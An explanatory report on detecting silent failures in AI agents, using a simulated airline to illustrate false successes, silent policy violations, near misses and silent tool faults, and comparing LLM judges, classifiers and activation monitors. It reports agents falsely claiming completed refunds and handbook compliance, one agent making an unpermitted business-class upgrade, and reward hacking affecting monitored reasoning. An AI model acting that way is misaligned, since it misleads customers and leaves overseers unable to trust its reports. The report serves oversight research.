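# Detecting silent failures in AI agents

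## Silent failures and the test oracle problem

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results until it writes a closing message. The harness is the code that executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. The trajectory, or transcript, is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The environment state is whatever the agent's actions read and change, such as databases, files and accounts.

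A silent failure is a run that breaks policy or gives a wrong result without an error, a crash or an admission of failure. Conventional software often stops at the point where it goes wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts a program that throws an exception with an agent that continues to a wrong or unsafe output, sometimes because of a poor decision many steps earlier. Because nothing signals the failure, someone has to check some other way whether the finished run was right. Software testers call this the oracle problem and have worked on it since the 1970s.

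### One cancellation, four failures

Much of the research on silent failures uses the simulated airline from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), which has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a policy document in plain English and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer. Neither model can see the database directly, so the agent has to call a tool to learn what a reservation contains. A successor, *τ²-bench*, keeps the airline and adds to it.

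The checks that follow use a simplified case from such an airline. A customer asks the agent to cancel a ticket and says that it is insured. Policy allows the cancellation only if the ticket is insured, though the benchmark's real policy also allows it in other cases, such as within 24 hours of booking. The agent has a lookup tool, which returns a booking, and a cancel tool, which marks a booking as cancelled. In a correct run, the agent looks up the booking, reads the insurance field, cancels or refuses accordingly, and tells the customer what it did.

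In variant A the record shows no insurance. The agent takes the customer's word, calls the cancel tool without checking the record, and confirms the cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls this a silent policy violation and attributes it to tools it terms policy-permissive. An airline's cancel tool may check only that the reservation exists before setting its status to cancelled. The rules on fare class, timing, insurance and flown segments appear only in a document that the model is supposed to apply. The paper contrasts this with a retail cancel tool that checks whether the order is still pending. If it isn't, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, and the agent can recover. The *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* page from SASY, a vendor of policy-enforcement software, lists two τ²-bench tasks in which customers make false claims. In one, the customer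 lies about having insurance. In the other, the customer claims to have booked that morning, although the record gives a date 13 days earlier.

Variant B can occur with an honest customer. The agent writes that it has cancelled the ticket and that the refund is on its way, but it never called the cancel tool, and the booking is still active. This is a false success, which Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that isn't recorded in the database. If the agent had crashed, refused or handed the case to a colleague, the customer would know that the matter was still open. Instead, the customer leaves satisfied, and nobody notices the failure until the refund doesn't arrive.

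In variant C, the agent cancels the ticket without checking for insurance. The ticket is insured, so the cancellation happens to be allowed. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) describe almost the same run, in which a customer truthfully says that the booking was made that morning and the agent cancels it without checking the date. They call this a near miss, a run that complied with policy by luck.

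If policy requires the lookup, a near miss is also a corrupt success, a broader term for a run that passes even though the agent broke the required procedure. Advani credits the term to Cao and colleagues (2026), who also apply it to runs in which the agent made up communications. A corrupt success does not have to involve luck. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on formally verified plans for agents, reproduces a τ²-bench run in which GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without first checking whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip. The agent had also upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit. The evaluator gave full credit because cancellation was the expected action and the database matched the expected state.

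In Variant D, the fault is in the lookup tool rather than the model. Suppose the customer has two bookings, one in June and one in September, and wants to cancel the September one. This time the agent does look up the booking, sending the customer's number and the September date to the tool. The tool ignores the date filter and returns the June booking, in the usual format and with the usual success code. The agent reads that this booking is insured and cancels it. It has followed every step of the procedure but cancelled the wrong trip. A tool response that reports success but does not answer the request is a silent tool fault.

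The variants differ in where they leave evidence.

| Variant | Kind of failure | Evidence in the transcript | Evidence in the final database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent policy violation | No lookup before the cancellation | An uninsured ticket with status "cancelled" |
| B | False success | A claim with no cancel call behind it | The ticket is still active |
| C | Near miss | No lookup before the cancellation | None |
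| D | Silent tool fault | The returned date differs from the requested one | The wrong booking has status "cancelled" |

Every sign of failure in the transcript column is something absent or slightly off. A reader skimming for problems finds a polite request, tool calls that went through (or none, in the false success) and a courteous confirmation. The uninsured ticket and the lucky cancellation can produce identical transcripts because they differ only in a database field that the agent never read. A monitor that has only the transcript can flag both runs for the missing lookup, but it cannot determine which one cost the airline money.

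An agent's closing message can make a silent failure harder to detect. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long company handbooks, reports on failed trajectories across models and domains. Nearly all ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. In one recurring pattern, the agent skipped a required check and then acted as if the check had passed. In another, it had the facts but misapplied them. For example, one inbox contained a vice president's order to dismiss an employee immediately, but the handbook accepts such orders only in writing from either of two other people. The model had retrieved everything it needed to hold the order and escalate. The paper concludes that the agent's self-report is the least reliable item in the trajectory, yet a busy supervisor often reads only the agent's summary.

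### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether observed behaviour is correct. The term first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. The simplest oracle is a list of expected outputs, which the tester works out beforehand and compares with what the program prints.

In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs", whose output testers cannot check against a known correct answer. People write some of these programs to find an answer they do not have, and would not need the program if they had it. Patel and Hierons (2018) observe in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* that researchers use "non-testable" and "oracle problem" interchangeably for any situation in which applying an oracle is infeasible.

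A deployed agent fits the description fairly well. An airline uses one so that employees don't have to work out the right response to each request, so no employee has that response available to compare with the agent's. Huo and colleagues add that, unlike with most older programs, the same request can lead to several different but equally acceptable responses, and what is acceptable can depend on the phrasing or on who is asking. A check for one expected text will therefore reject good runs, but loosening it enough to accept them all may also let bad runs pass.

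Benchmarks avoid the test oracle problem by fixing the correct outcome in advance. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy permits only one outcome, and recorded the database changes that lead to it. They compare the final database with that recorded answer, so the conversation can vary freely. But a live customer's request has no recorded answer, so a method that works in the benchmark may have nothing to compare against in deployment.

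Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four categories by the source of the oracle's information. These categories cover most of the methods people now try on agents.

Specified oracles (317 publications) check a program's behaviour against a formal specification. For the airline, the specification might require that a ticket's insurance field say yes if its status changes to cancelled. Barr and colleagues list three obstacles: often no formal specification exists, one that does exist leaves out detail and can be imprecise, and somebody has to match its abstract terms to the program's concrete output. The first obstacle applies to an airline's policy document, which is written in English and so is not a formal specification.

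Derived oracles (245) take their information from other available sources, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or records of other executions. They include metamorphic relations, which must hold between the results of related inputs, and pseudo-oracles, which are independently written second versions of the program whose output should match the original's.

Implicit oracles (76) rely on general knowledge about what is nearly always wrong. The standard example is a crash, but deadlocks and memory leaks also count. Implicit oracles need no specification or domain knowledge, so the same one works for almost any program. Barr and colleagues point out that they still depend on context, because a crash may be the desired behaviour for a system whose job is to find crashes.

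The last category (56) covers cases with no automatable oracle, where a person has to judge the behaviour. Research here tries to reduce the effort this takes, for example by cutting test cases down to the steps that matter or by choosing realistic inputs that are quick to understand.

Many of these oracles are partial, meaning that they can check only some behaviours or properties. The rule about the insurance field, for example, rejects variant A but not variant B, where no ticket changed status, or variant D, where the cancelled ticket did carry insurance.

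For an agent, the implicit oracles include exceptions in the harness, error codes from tools, and timeouts. They require almost no extra work, and every one of them accepts all four runs in the airline example. More exactly, then, a failure is silent when the run is wrong and the implicit oracles accept it. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the environment as much as on the model. If a programmer moves the insurance rule into the cancel tool, the cancellation in variant A returns an error and the failure is loud. The tools in the benchmark airline enforce some rules but not others. Yao and colleagues explain that a payment method missing from the customer's profile triggers an error. But the agent itself fills in how many bags the customer must pay for, and no tool checks the number against the baggage rules.

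Error messages can also appear at a harmless step and not at the one that causes the failure. Yao and colleagues describe a run from their retail domain in which a customer wants to swap a desk lamp for a dimmer one. A lookup by email address fails with a "user not found" error, so the agent asks for a name and postcode and finds the account. Later it offers two lamps as matches, one of which is no dimmer than the customer's current lamp. The simulated customer picks that one, the exchange goes through, and the agent reports success. An alarm on tool errors would have fired at the harmless failed lookup but not at the exchange.

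### Missed failures and false alarms

Barr and colleagues give definitions that make an oracle's mistakes precise. Let *a* stand for one run. In their formalism this is a sequence of stimuli and observations, and it may include anything observable that matters to the test, the state of a database as well as the printed output. An oracle *D* maps runs to true (accept) or false (reject), and it may be undefined for some of them. Alongside it they imagine a ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that is defined for every run and always gives the right answer. Outside trivial cases nobody has *G*, but it provides something to measure *D* against:

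- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*. Whatever the oracle accepts really is correct, so it misses no failure.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*. Whatever is correct gets accepted, so the oracle raises no false alarm.

Soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone. An oracle that rejects every run is sound, and one that accepts every run is complete, but neither is useful. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general have both properties. The alarm on tool errors has neither. It is not sound because it accepts the cancellation of the uninsured ticket, where *D(a)* is true and *G(a)* is false. It is not complete because it would reject a run in which the agent met an error, recovered and finished the task properly.

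In work on bug-finding tools, "sound" and "complete" often have the reverse of the survey's meanings. A sound tool reports only real bugs, so it raises no false alarms, and a complete tool finds every bug. The meanings are reversed because the survey defines the terms by the runs an oracle accepts, while work on tools defines them by the faults a tool reports. From here on, this report therefore uses "missed failure" for accepting a bad run and "false alarm" for rejecting a good one. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses similar terms, "the miss" and "the false alarm". Kaner concludes that an oracle is better thought of as a heuristic, a tool that helps people decide and sometimes misleads them.

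"Silent failure" has a rival meaning too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines the automatic checkers that grade simulated robots. There a "silent failure" is credit withheld from a robot that did what the instruction asked, by a route or to an end state that the checker does not recognise. In the terms used here that is a false alarm. The paper's "phantom success" is a missed failure: credit for a robot that did part of the task, or did something else, or only passed through the accepted state on its way elsewhere. (The benchmark ends the episode at the first state the checker accepts, so passing through is enough.)

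### Right by coincidence

Suppose a programmer means to write a function that squares its input but writes one that doubles it. The function returns 6 for the input 3, which is obviously wrong, but it returns the correct answer, 4, for the input 2. Testers call it coincidental correctness when a faulty execution still yields the right output. Patel and Hierons note that comparing a program's output with that of a second implementation cannot reveal coincidental correctness, because detecting it requires information about what happens inside the program.

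The near miss in variant C is the agent's version of this problem. The missing lookup is the faulty step, and the insured ticket corresponds to the input 2. Rabinovich and colleagues describe three possible outcomes when compliance is left to the agent's best effort. The agent may fetch the reservation and inspect it, as desired. It may skip the check and break the policy, in which case the final state differs from the expected one and the benchmark detects the failure. Or it may skip the check and still reach the right state, in which case comparing final states does not reveal the skipped check.

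The customer in that last case was entitled to the cancellation, so the run arguably did no harm. But the agent had not checked whether the customer had insurance, and an agent that behaves this way produces variant A when a customer without insurance says the same thing. Rabinovich and colleagues give a second example from a clinic, where the size of a discount depends on membership tier. A patient who books an appointment mentions being a Gold member, and virtually all the agents they describe compute the payment without looking up the membership. The amount is right for real Gold members, but anyone else can get the discount by claiming to be one. A near miss therefore matters mainly as a warning that the agent can fail with other customers, and how much it matters depends on how many of them are mistaken or dishonest.

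An oracle that accepts variant C makes a mistake only if the ground truth *G* covers the procedure as well as the final state; otherwise, the run is correct. Barr and colleagues' definitions allow either reading, since a run can include the tool calls along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a matching database and the right information in the replies may be necessary for a successful episode in their benchmark but are not sufficient, since an agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Advani makes the same distinction between outcome and procedure. A false success gets a reward of 0 and a corrupt success a reward of 1, so no run is both, and a search that starts from runs with a reward of 0 will never find a corrupt success. Anyone reporting a detection rate needs to state which ground truth they used.

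### Precision, recall and AUROC

Experiments on detectors mostly report precision, recall and the false alarm rate. For example, the airline agent might fail in 20 of 100 runs, and a monitor might flag 24 runs, 16 of them real failures. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are failures, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of good runs that the monitor flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%.

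Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If the same monitor, which catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, reads 1,000 runs that contain only 20 failures, it still catches 16 of them. But it also flags 98 of the 980 good runs, so precision drops to 16 out of 114, or 14%. A reviewer would read about seven flagged transcripts for each real failure. Precision on a benchmark with many failures is therefore a poor predictor of precision in a service where failures are rare.

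Precision also applies to a gate, a deterministic check that allows or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs. Reddy and colleagues measured 100% precision for one gate, over 161 rejections, and 5% for another in the same suite.

Many detectors give a score and let the user choose how high it must be to flag a run. In Barr and colleagues' formalism, these detectors can be treated as probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. A yes-or-no verdict can also be converted into a score. Advani asks an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a run succeeded, for its verdict and its confidence. If the judge answers "completed" with confidence 0.9, the run gets a suspicion score of 0.1. If it answers "not completed" with the same confidence, the score is 0.9.

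AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises such scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Take two failures with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and five successes with scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure at 0.9 outscores all five successes and the failure at 0.4 outscores three, so the failure scores higher in 8 of the 10 possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.8. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every failure above every success gets 1.

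The user still has to choose a threshold. If the user flags everything above 0.7, the detector in this example catches one of the two failures with no false alarms, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. At a threshold of 0.35, it catches both failures but also flags two good runs, so recall is 100% and precision is 50%. If there were ten times as many successes with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would still be 0.8, but the lower threshold would produce 20 false alarms for 2 failures, and precision would fall to 9%. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore produce more false alarms than a review team would tolerate.

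Advani's AUROCs also depend on which runs make up the pairs. On τ²-bench, they measure how well judges separate false successes from genuine ones, which is what an operator wants to know. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, they measure how well judges separate false successes from failures that the agent admitted. The AppWorld figure therefore does not show how well a judge can tell a false claim of success from a true one.

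## Monitors that read the transcript or the model's activations

The harness already stores the transcript of every run, so the simplest way to look for silent failures is to have software read it. Advani calls an LLM judge the standard way to do this. The judge reads the transcript and answers a question, such as whether the agent completed the customer's task, without anyone having to label past runs. To catch the false success in variant B, the judge would have to detect that the agent gave the confirmation without making a cancel call.

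Training a classifier requires past runs whose success or failure is already known. A program first converts each run into a list of numbers. In the simplest version, called TF-IDF, each number measures how often a word or a pair of adjacent words occurs in the run, with less weight for those that occur in most runs. Logistic regression then fits a coefficient for each word or pair, multiplies each number by its coefficient, and adds the products to give a score. The coefficients reflect only which wording accompanied failure in the training data, not any knowledge of insurance or refunds.

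A distance detector needs only examples of good runs. It averages them and scores each new run by its distance from that average. It can compare the text, simple counts such as the number of steps, or the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes its input. Recording activations requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model from a developer can't do it.

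### How often agents falsely claim success

Advani compared judges with trained classifiers on false successes. The τ²-bench part of the study used 9,876 graded runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, of which 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases from two lists, because the benchmark's grade does not show what the agent claimed. The first list has completion claims, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and the second has admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message has phrases from only the first list, and as an honest failure if it has phrases from only the second. Runs with both or neither are ambiguous.

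| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. Across the three domains, 616 failures (36%) were false successes.

The figure for telecom may be low because it is a dual-control domain, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of the environment and more easily expose a false claim before the conversation ends. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change anything. If that is the reason, an operator could prevent many false successes by giving customers a way to check. But there is only one dual-control domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ in other ways. For example, many involve troubleshooting a device.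 Advani treats the pattern as an observation, not a demonstrated cause.

The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its written reasoning for these false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking typically explained why the action should have worked, without checking the database, and then moved on to informing the customer.

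AppWorld's agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field, which provides a label that doesn't depend on phrasing, and the benchmark's tests check the result independently. Two of the four agent designs in the data always write "success", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without writing anything. That left 1,879 failed runs out of 8,190 total runs, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of those failures (75.8%). The two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of those claims were false. However, the agents used old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder).

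### Why the judges missed them

Advani tested judges on 295 τ²-bench runs, split roughly equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, each with five prompts. The simplest prompt showed the whole transcript and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The other four removed the closing message, removed everything the agent had written, added a checklist, or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

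Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at separating false successes from true ones when it read the transcript without the closing message, with an AUROC of 0.640. With the whole transcript, it reached 0.576 and GPT-4o reached 0.488, slightly worse than chance. Advani then gave three of the judges the benchmark's own task specification, including the list of expected actions, which the agent never had. The judges then had to do little more than compare two lists, but the best AUROC was 0.632.

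Advani's explanation is that judges give too much credit to confident wording. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with admissions of failure. As this explanation predicts, removing the closing message helped four of the five judges, but only a little, so the closing message can't be the whole problem.

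Advani also compared false successes with honest failures, and the judges' AUROCs fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, far below chance. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Advani had asked the judges whether the agent completed the task, and in both groups it had not. Being more certain about the failures the agent admitted is not in itself a mistake.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests judges by planting faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Each faulty run has a clean twin that differs by a single edit, and a judge gets credit only for flagging the faulty run more often than its twin. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the clean twins just as often because its input was the same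 in both cases.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults, including refunds issued without the required eligibility check, and none of the 100 clean runs. It still rarely checked the reply itself, and it caught only 9 of 50 faults that were invented promises to the customer. Of those 9, 8 contained the same sentence. This fits Advani's result, because false successes also consist of an unsupported claim in the final message. The perfect score on the other faults is partly due to the setting, where all correct runs follow one six-step script and a deviation is easier to spot than in a free conversation. Model size also mattered, as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions flagged every clean run.

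Simple classifiers separated Advani's false successes from true successes much better than the judges did. When no task appeared in both the training and test data, logistic regression on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.849. Boosted decision trees reached 0.825, and DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, reached 0.827. On AppWorld, boosted trees given only the sequence of API calls reached 0.953. In a typical false success there, the agent made a series of read requests, such as repeated lookups of past payments, then claimed success without making any request that changed anything. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to place an order.

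### Problems with the comparison

In a sample of 200 failed runs, human labels matched the phrase-based labels in 91.5% of cases. But the phrase search does not check whether the claimed action is what went wrong. In variant A, the agent cancels an uninsured ticket and truthfully says so. Because the benchmark gives a reward of 0 and the message contains a completion phrase, the run counts as a false success even though the claim is true. Some of the 616 cases may therefore be policy violations or wrong actions that the agent reported truthfully.

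The labels may also favour the classifiers. Advani selected false successes that contained a completion phrase and no admission, but included true successes whatever their closing message, even runs in which the agent correctly refused a request. A classifier can therefore learn to rank refusals as safe without detecting whether a claim is true. In Advani's tests for this effect, removing the 30 most informative words and word pairs lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier that was not given the closing message still reached 0.924.

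Those checks make it unlikely that the classifier simply reproduces the phrase lists. The scores in those checks are close to the 0.940 that boosted trees reached when Advani divided the runs at random, which put the same tasks in both training and testing. With that overlap, a classifier can do well partly by recognising tasks that agents often fail. The drop from 0.940 to 0.825 on unseen tasks suggests how much this matters.

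AppWorld's labels avoid the circularity, but its judges saw a list of API calls without the data those calls returned, and under one prompt they did not see the task either. GPT-4o did best, with an AUROC of 0.537, but this comparison contained no true successes, so the correct answer to the question about completion was always "no".

Benchmark grades can be wrong as well. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected more than 1,300 runs by web agents, had experts label each one for success, side effects and needless repetition, and used the labels to evaluate 12 LLM judges. The rule-based graders common in web benchmarks rejected many runs that the experts accepted, which made some agents look worse than they were. If τ²-bench has similar errors, some runs counted as false successes actually succeeded, and judges were right to accept them.

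For an operator, moving a classifier to a new domain is the larger obstacle. When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC of logistic regression fell to about 0.69. Moving to an unseen model was much easier, with an average AUROC of 0.90. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised logistic regression to between 0.79 and 0.83 but made boosted trees worse. So a company with a new kind of agent first has to find and confirm dozens of its own false successes by some other method.

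### False alarms when failures are rare

Advani also measured how well the classifiers work when a review team reads only the highest-scoring runs. When the boosted-tree classifier flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and 50% of the flagged runs were false successes. These figures exclude honest and ambiguous failures, leaving 616 false successes (about 7% of the runs) and 8,146 true successes.

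In 10,000 runs with that proportion, 700 would be false successes and 9,300 would be true ones. The classifier would flag 1,000 runs, of which 504 would be false successes and 496 true successes. Its false alarm rate would be 496 out of 9,300, or 5.3%.

Now suppose the agent is better and only 100 of the 10,000 runs are false successes. With the same threshold, the classifier still catches 72% of them, or 72 runs. It also flags 5.3% of the 9,900 good runs, or about 528. Precision drops to 72 out of 600, or 12%, and the reviewers read about eight transcripts for each failure they find.

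Even that may be optimistic, because the 72% recall probably applies to tasks that were in the classifier's training data. Advani reports recall at flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Converting each flag rate to a false alarm rate, as above, and joining the three points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the 0.940 for the random split than to the 0.825 for unseen tasks.

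Advani's comparison with the best judge, whose recall was only 13% at the same flag rate, needs a similar conversion. The judge's precision was 58%, which is possible only if about 45% of the runs it read were false successes. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of those runs would catch only 22% of the false successes, so the two recall figures cannot be compared directly. When the flag rates are converted to false alarm rates, the classifier still outperforms the judge, at least on a domain it has been calibrated for. It caught 72% of false successes while flagging 5.3% of good runs, and the judge caught 13% while flagging about 7.6%.

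A judge that raises no false alarms in a small test may still have a nonzero false alarm rate, which can lower its precision considerably when few runs are faulty. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would be 100% with no false alarms but 55% at a rate of 3.6%. Under the same assumption, the judge that saw only the reply would have a precision of 9%.

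### Distance from good runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector that needs no labelled failures. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in its final layer, at the last token of the prompt before each action. From the successful runs they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each activation. The distance of step *t* from normal is

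*z_t* = ‖(*h_t* − μ) / σ‖₂ / √*d*

Here *h_t* is the list of activations at that step and *d* is the number of activations, 4,096 for this model. The formula subtracts each activation's mean, divides by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by √*d*. If there were only four activations, lying 1, −1, 2 and 0 standard deviations from their means, the squares would add up to 6 and the distance would be √6 / √4, or about 1.22. Dividing by √*d* keeps scores comparable between models of different sizes.

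A run's score is the largest *z_t* among its steps, so one very unusual step makes the whole run look suspicious. The operator sets the threshold using only good runs, for example at the score that 10% of them exceed.

The main test used 660 airline and retail runs from τ-bench, of which 64 succeeded. When Naagarajan and Streif scored a successful run, they left that run out of the average.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
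|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 |
| Repeated calls and text | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 |
| Distance of the text from good runs | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 |
| LLM judge (Mistral Small 24B) | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 |

The judge labeled 99% of the runs failures, including nearly all the successes, so the table uses the probability of failure it assigned to each run. On average, that probability was slightly higher for successful runs than for failed ones. Naagarajan and Streif point out that some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database. A correct run can therefore end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one, and the two can't be told apart from the transcript. They tested one judge with one prompt and do not claim that the result holds for judges in general.

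The number of steps alone detects failure surprisingly well, even though it ignores what the transcript says. Failing agents on the airline tasks tended to work longer before giving up, and the activation score partly reflects this. Correcting for transcript length lowers the activation score's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679.

Many of the failed runs also contained tool errors, which an ordinary alarm could catch. To exclude these, Naagarajan and Streif pooled several sets of runs and dropped every run in which any tool returned an error. No other experiment comes closer to testing failures without symptoms. On the remaining 73 failures and 62 successes, activation distance was the best detector but reached only 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. At that score, it would rank a failure above a success about five times in eight. Text distance reached 0.582, with an interval that includes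 chance.

Some of these failures still left a sign that a customer would notice. Replaying the main test's runs showed that the agent took an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the others it stopped early, often by transferring the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif count such a hand-off as a silent failure because the system raises no error, whereas Advani's phrase list would usually classify it as an honest failure. Naagarajan and Streif's results therefore apply more to agents that give up than to agents that cancel the wrong ticket and announce success.

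Arithmetic problems are closer to that second situation, since a failure is a confident wrong answer. On 1,319 school maths problems, activation distance scored 0.733 with Qwen2.5 7B, against 0.579 for text distance. With Mistral Small 24B, activation distance scored 0.631, slightly below text distance for the same model.

Naagarajan and Streif also replaced GPT-4o with a smaller open model as the simulated customer. The AUROC of text distance fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of activation distance rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The text monitor's performance thus depended partly on which model played the customer. The same could be true of any monitor tested with simulated customers, including Advani's classifiers, since τ²-bench also simulates its customers.

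Activation distance also needed few good runs as a reference. In a smaller set of runs, five were enough for an AUROC above 0.8, and mixing in unlabelled failures until they made up 30% of the reference did not lower the AUROC. But false alarms remain a problem. A score combining activations, text distance and tool errors caught 63% of failures but also flagged 10% of good runs. If 5% of all runs fail, 25% of the flagged runs would be failures, and if 1% fail, 6% would be. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a score to decide which runs people review first.

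### Detectors with 98% accuracy

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They collected runs from two multi-agent systems, a stock market assistant and a research and writing assistant. Boosted trees reached 98% accuracy on the first system and 95% on the second. SVDD, which learns a boundary around normal runs and flags whatever falls outside it, reached 96% and 90%.

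The difference is largely due to what counted as a failure. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, a cycle or drift. They took errors from the status recorded in the logs, so those failures did raise an error and were not silent in that sense. A cycle meant an agent or tool ran more than once, and drift meant the run departed from the path an expert had set for that request.

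The number of tool calls, the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps ranked among the detectors' most important inputs. But a run with more steps than distinct steps has repeated a step, which is nearly the definition of a cycle, so a detector that finds cycles from these counts has mostly recovered the labelling rule. The rule is also strict enough to flag an agent that calls the same tool twice to look up two bookings for one customer, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

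Only runs that drifted without an error or a cycle are candidates for quiet failure. The categories overlap, but the published counts set limits on how many there were. In the stock market data, 2,921 runs were anomalous, 1,484 had cycles and 1,245 had errors. Between 192 and 1,437 runs must therefore have drifted without either, or 7% to 49% of the anomalies. (The counts need some caution: the normal and anomalous runs add up to 4,725, while the paper gives a total of 4,275.)

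Boosted trees missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock market test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to be short and to drift without a cycle or an error, and their counts looked normal. They call these runs strong examples of silent failure. Their list of failure types also includes answers that leave out requested information and tools that fail silently, but the labels do not cover either. All four airline variants might pass such a detector. It would catch the false success in variant B only if the expert's path included the cancel call and the missing step changed the counts enough.

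### Judges that can look things up

The judges behind the weak AUROCs above, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2024 and 2025. A stronger model from late 2026 may well judge the same transcripts better, but it would still miss some failures. In the airline example, the transcripts of the uninsured ticket and the lucky cancellation can be identical, and Mohammadi points out more generally that a judge must flag two runs at the same rate if it receives the same input for both.

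Judges of phone agents have a similar limit, because they often work from screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies their hardest errors. Judges accepted failed runs when the last screen resembled the right one, when the agent had done only part of the task, or when it had ignored a condition such as "cheapest". They rejected successful runs when the change was not visible, such as an item deleted from a database. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 120 runs by computer-use agents. An LLM judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions matched the human verdict on 95 runs, while a program that read the application's state matched it on 113.

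A judge can also have its own tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses that name for a judge that runs explicit checks, such as opening a file or querying the environment, and bases its verdict on the results. In the airline example, such a judge could look up the ticket's insurance field to tell variant A from variant C.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools help a model judge an agent's work, using 516 runs that involved web research, files and databases, or office software. For all but the web research runs, Shi and colleagues replayed each run to restore its final state, so that the judge could inspect the result. Judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on average than judges without them on F1, which combines precision and recall, but they still averaged only 0.72. Access to the evidence does not ensure that a judge looks in the right place. The two models tested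 with tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, also date from 2025.

### When training changes what the monitor reads

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. An agent may mention in its reasoning that it is skipping a check, even if its message to the customer leaves this out. How useful this monitoring is depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good grade without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

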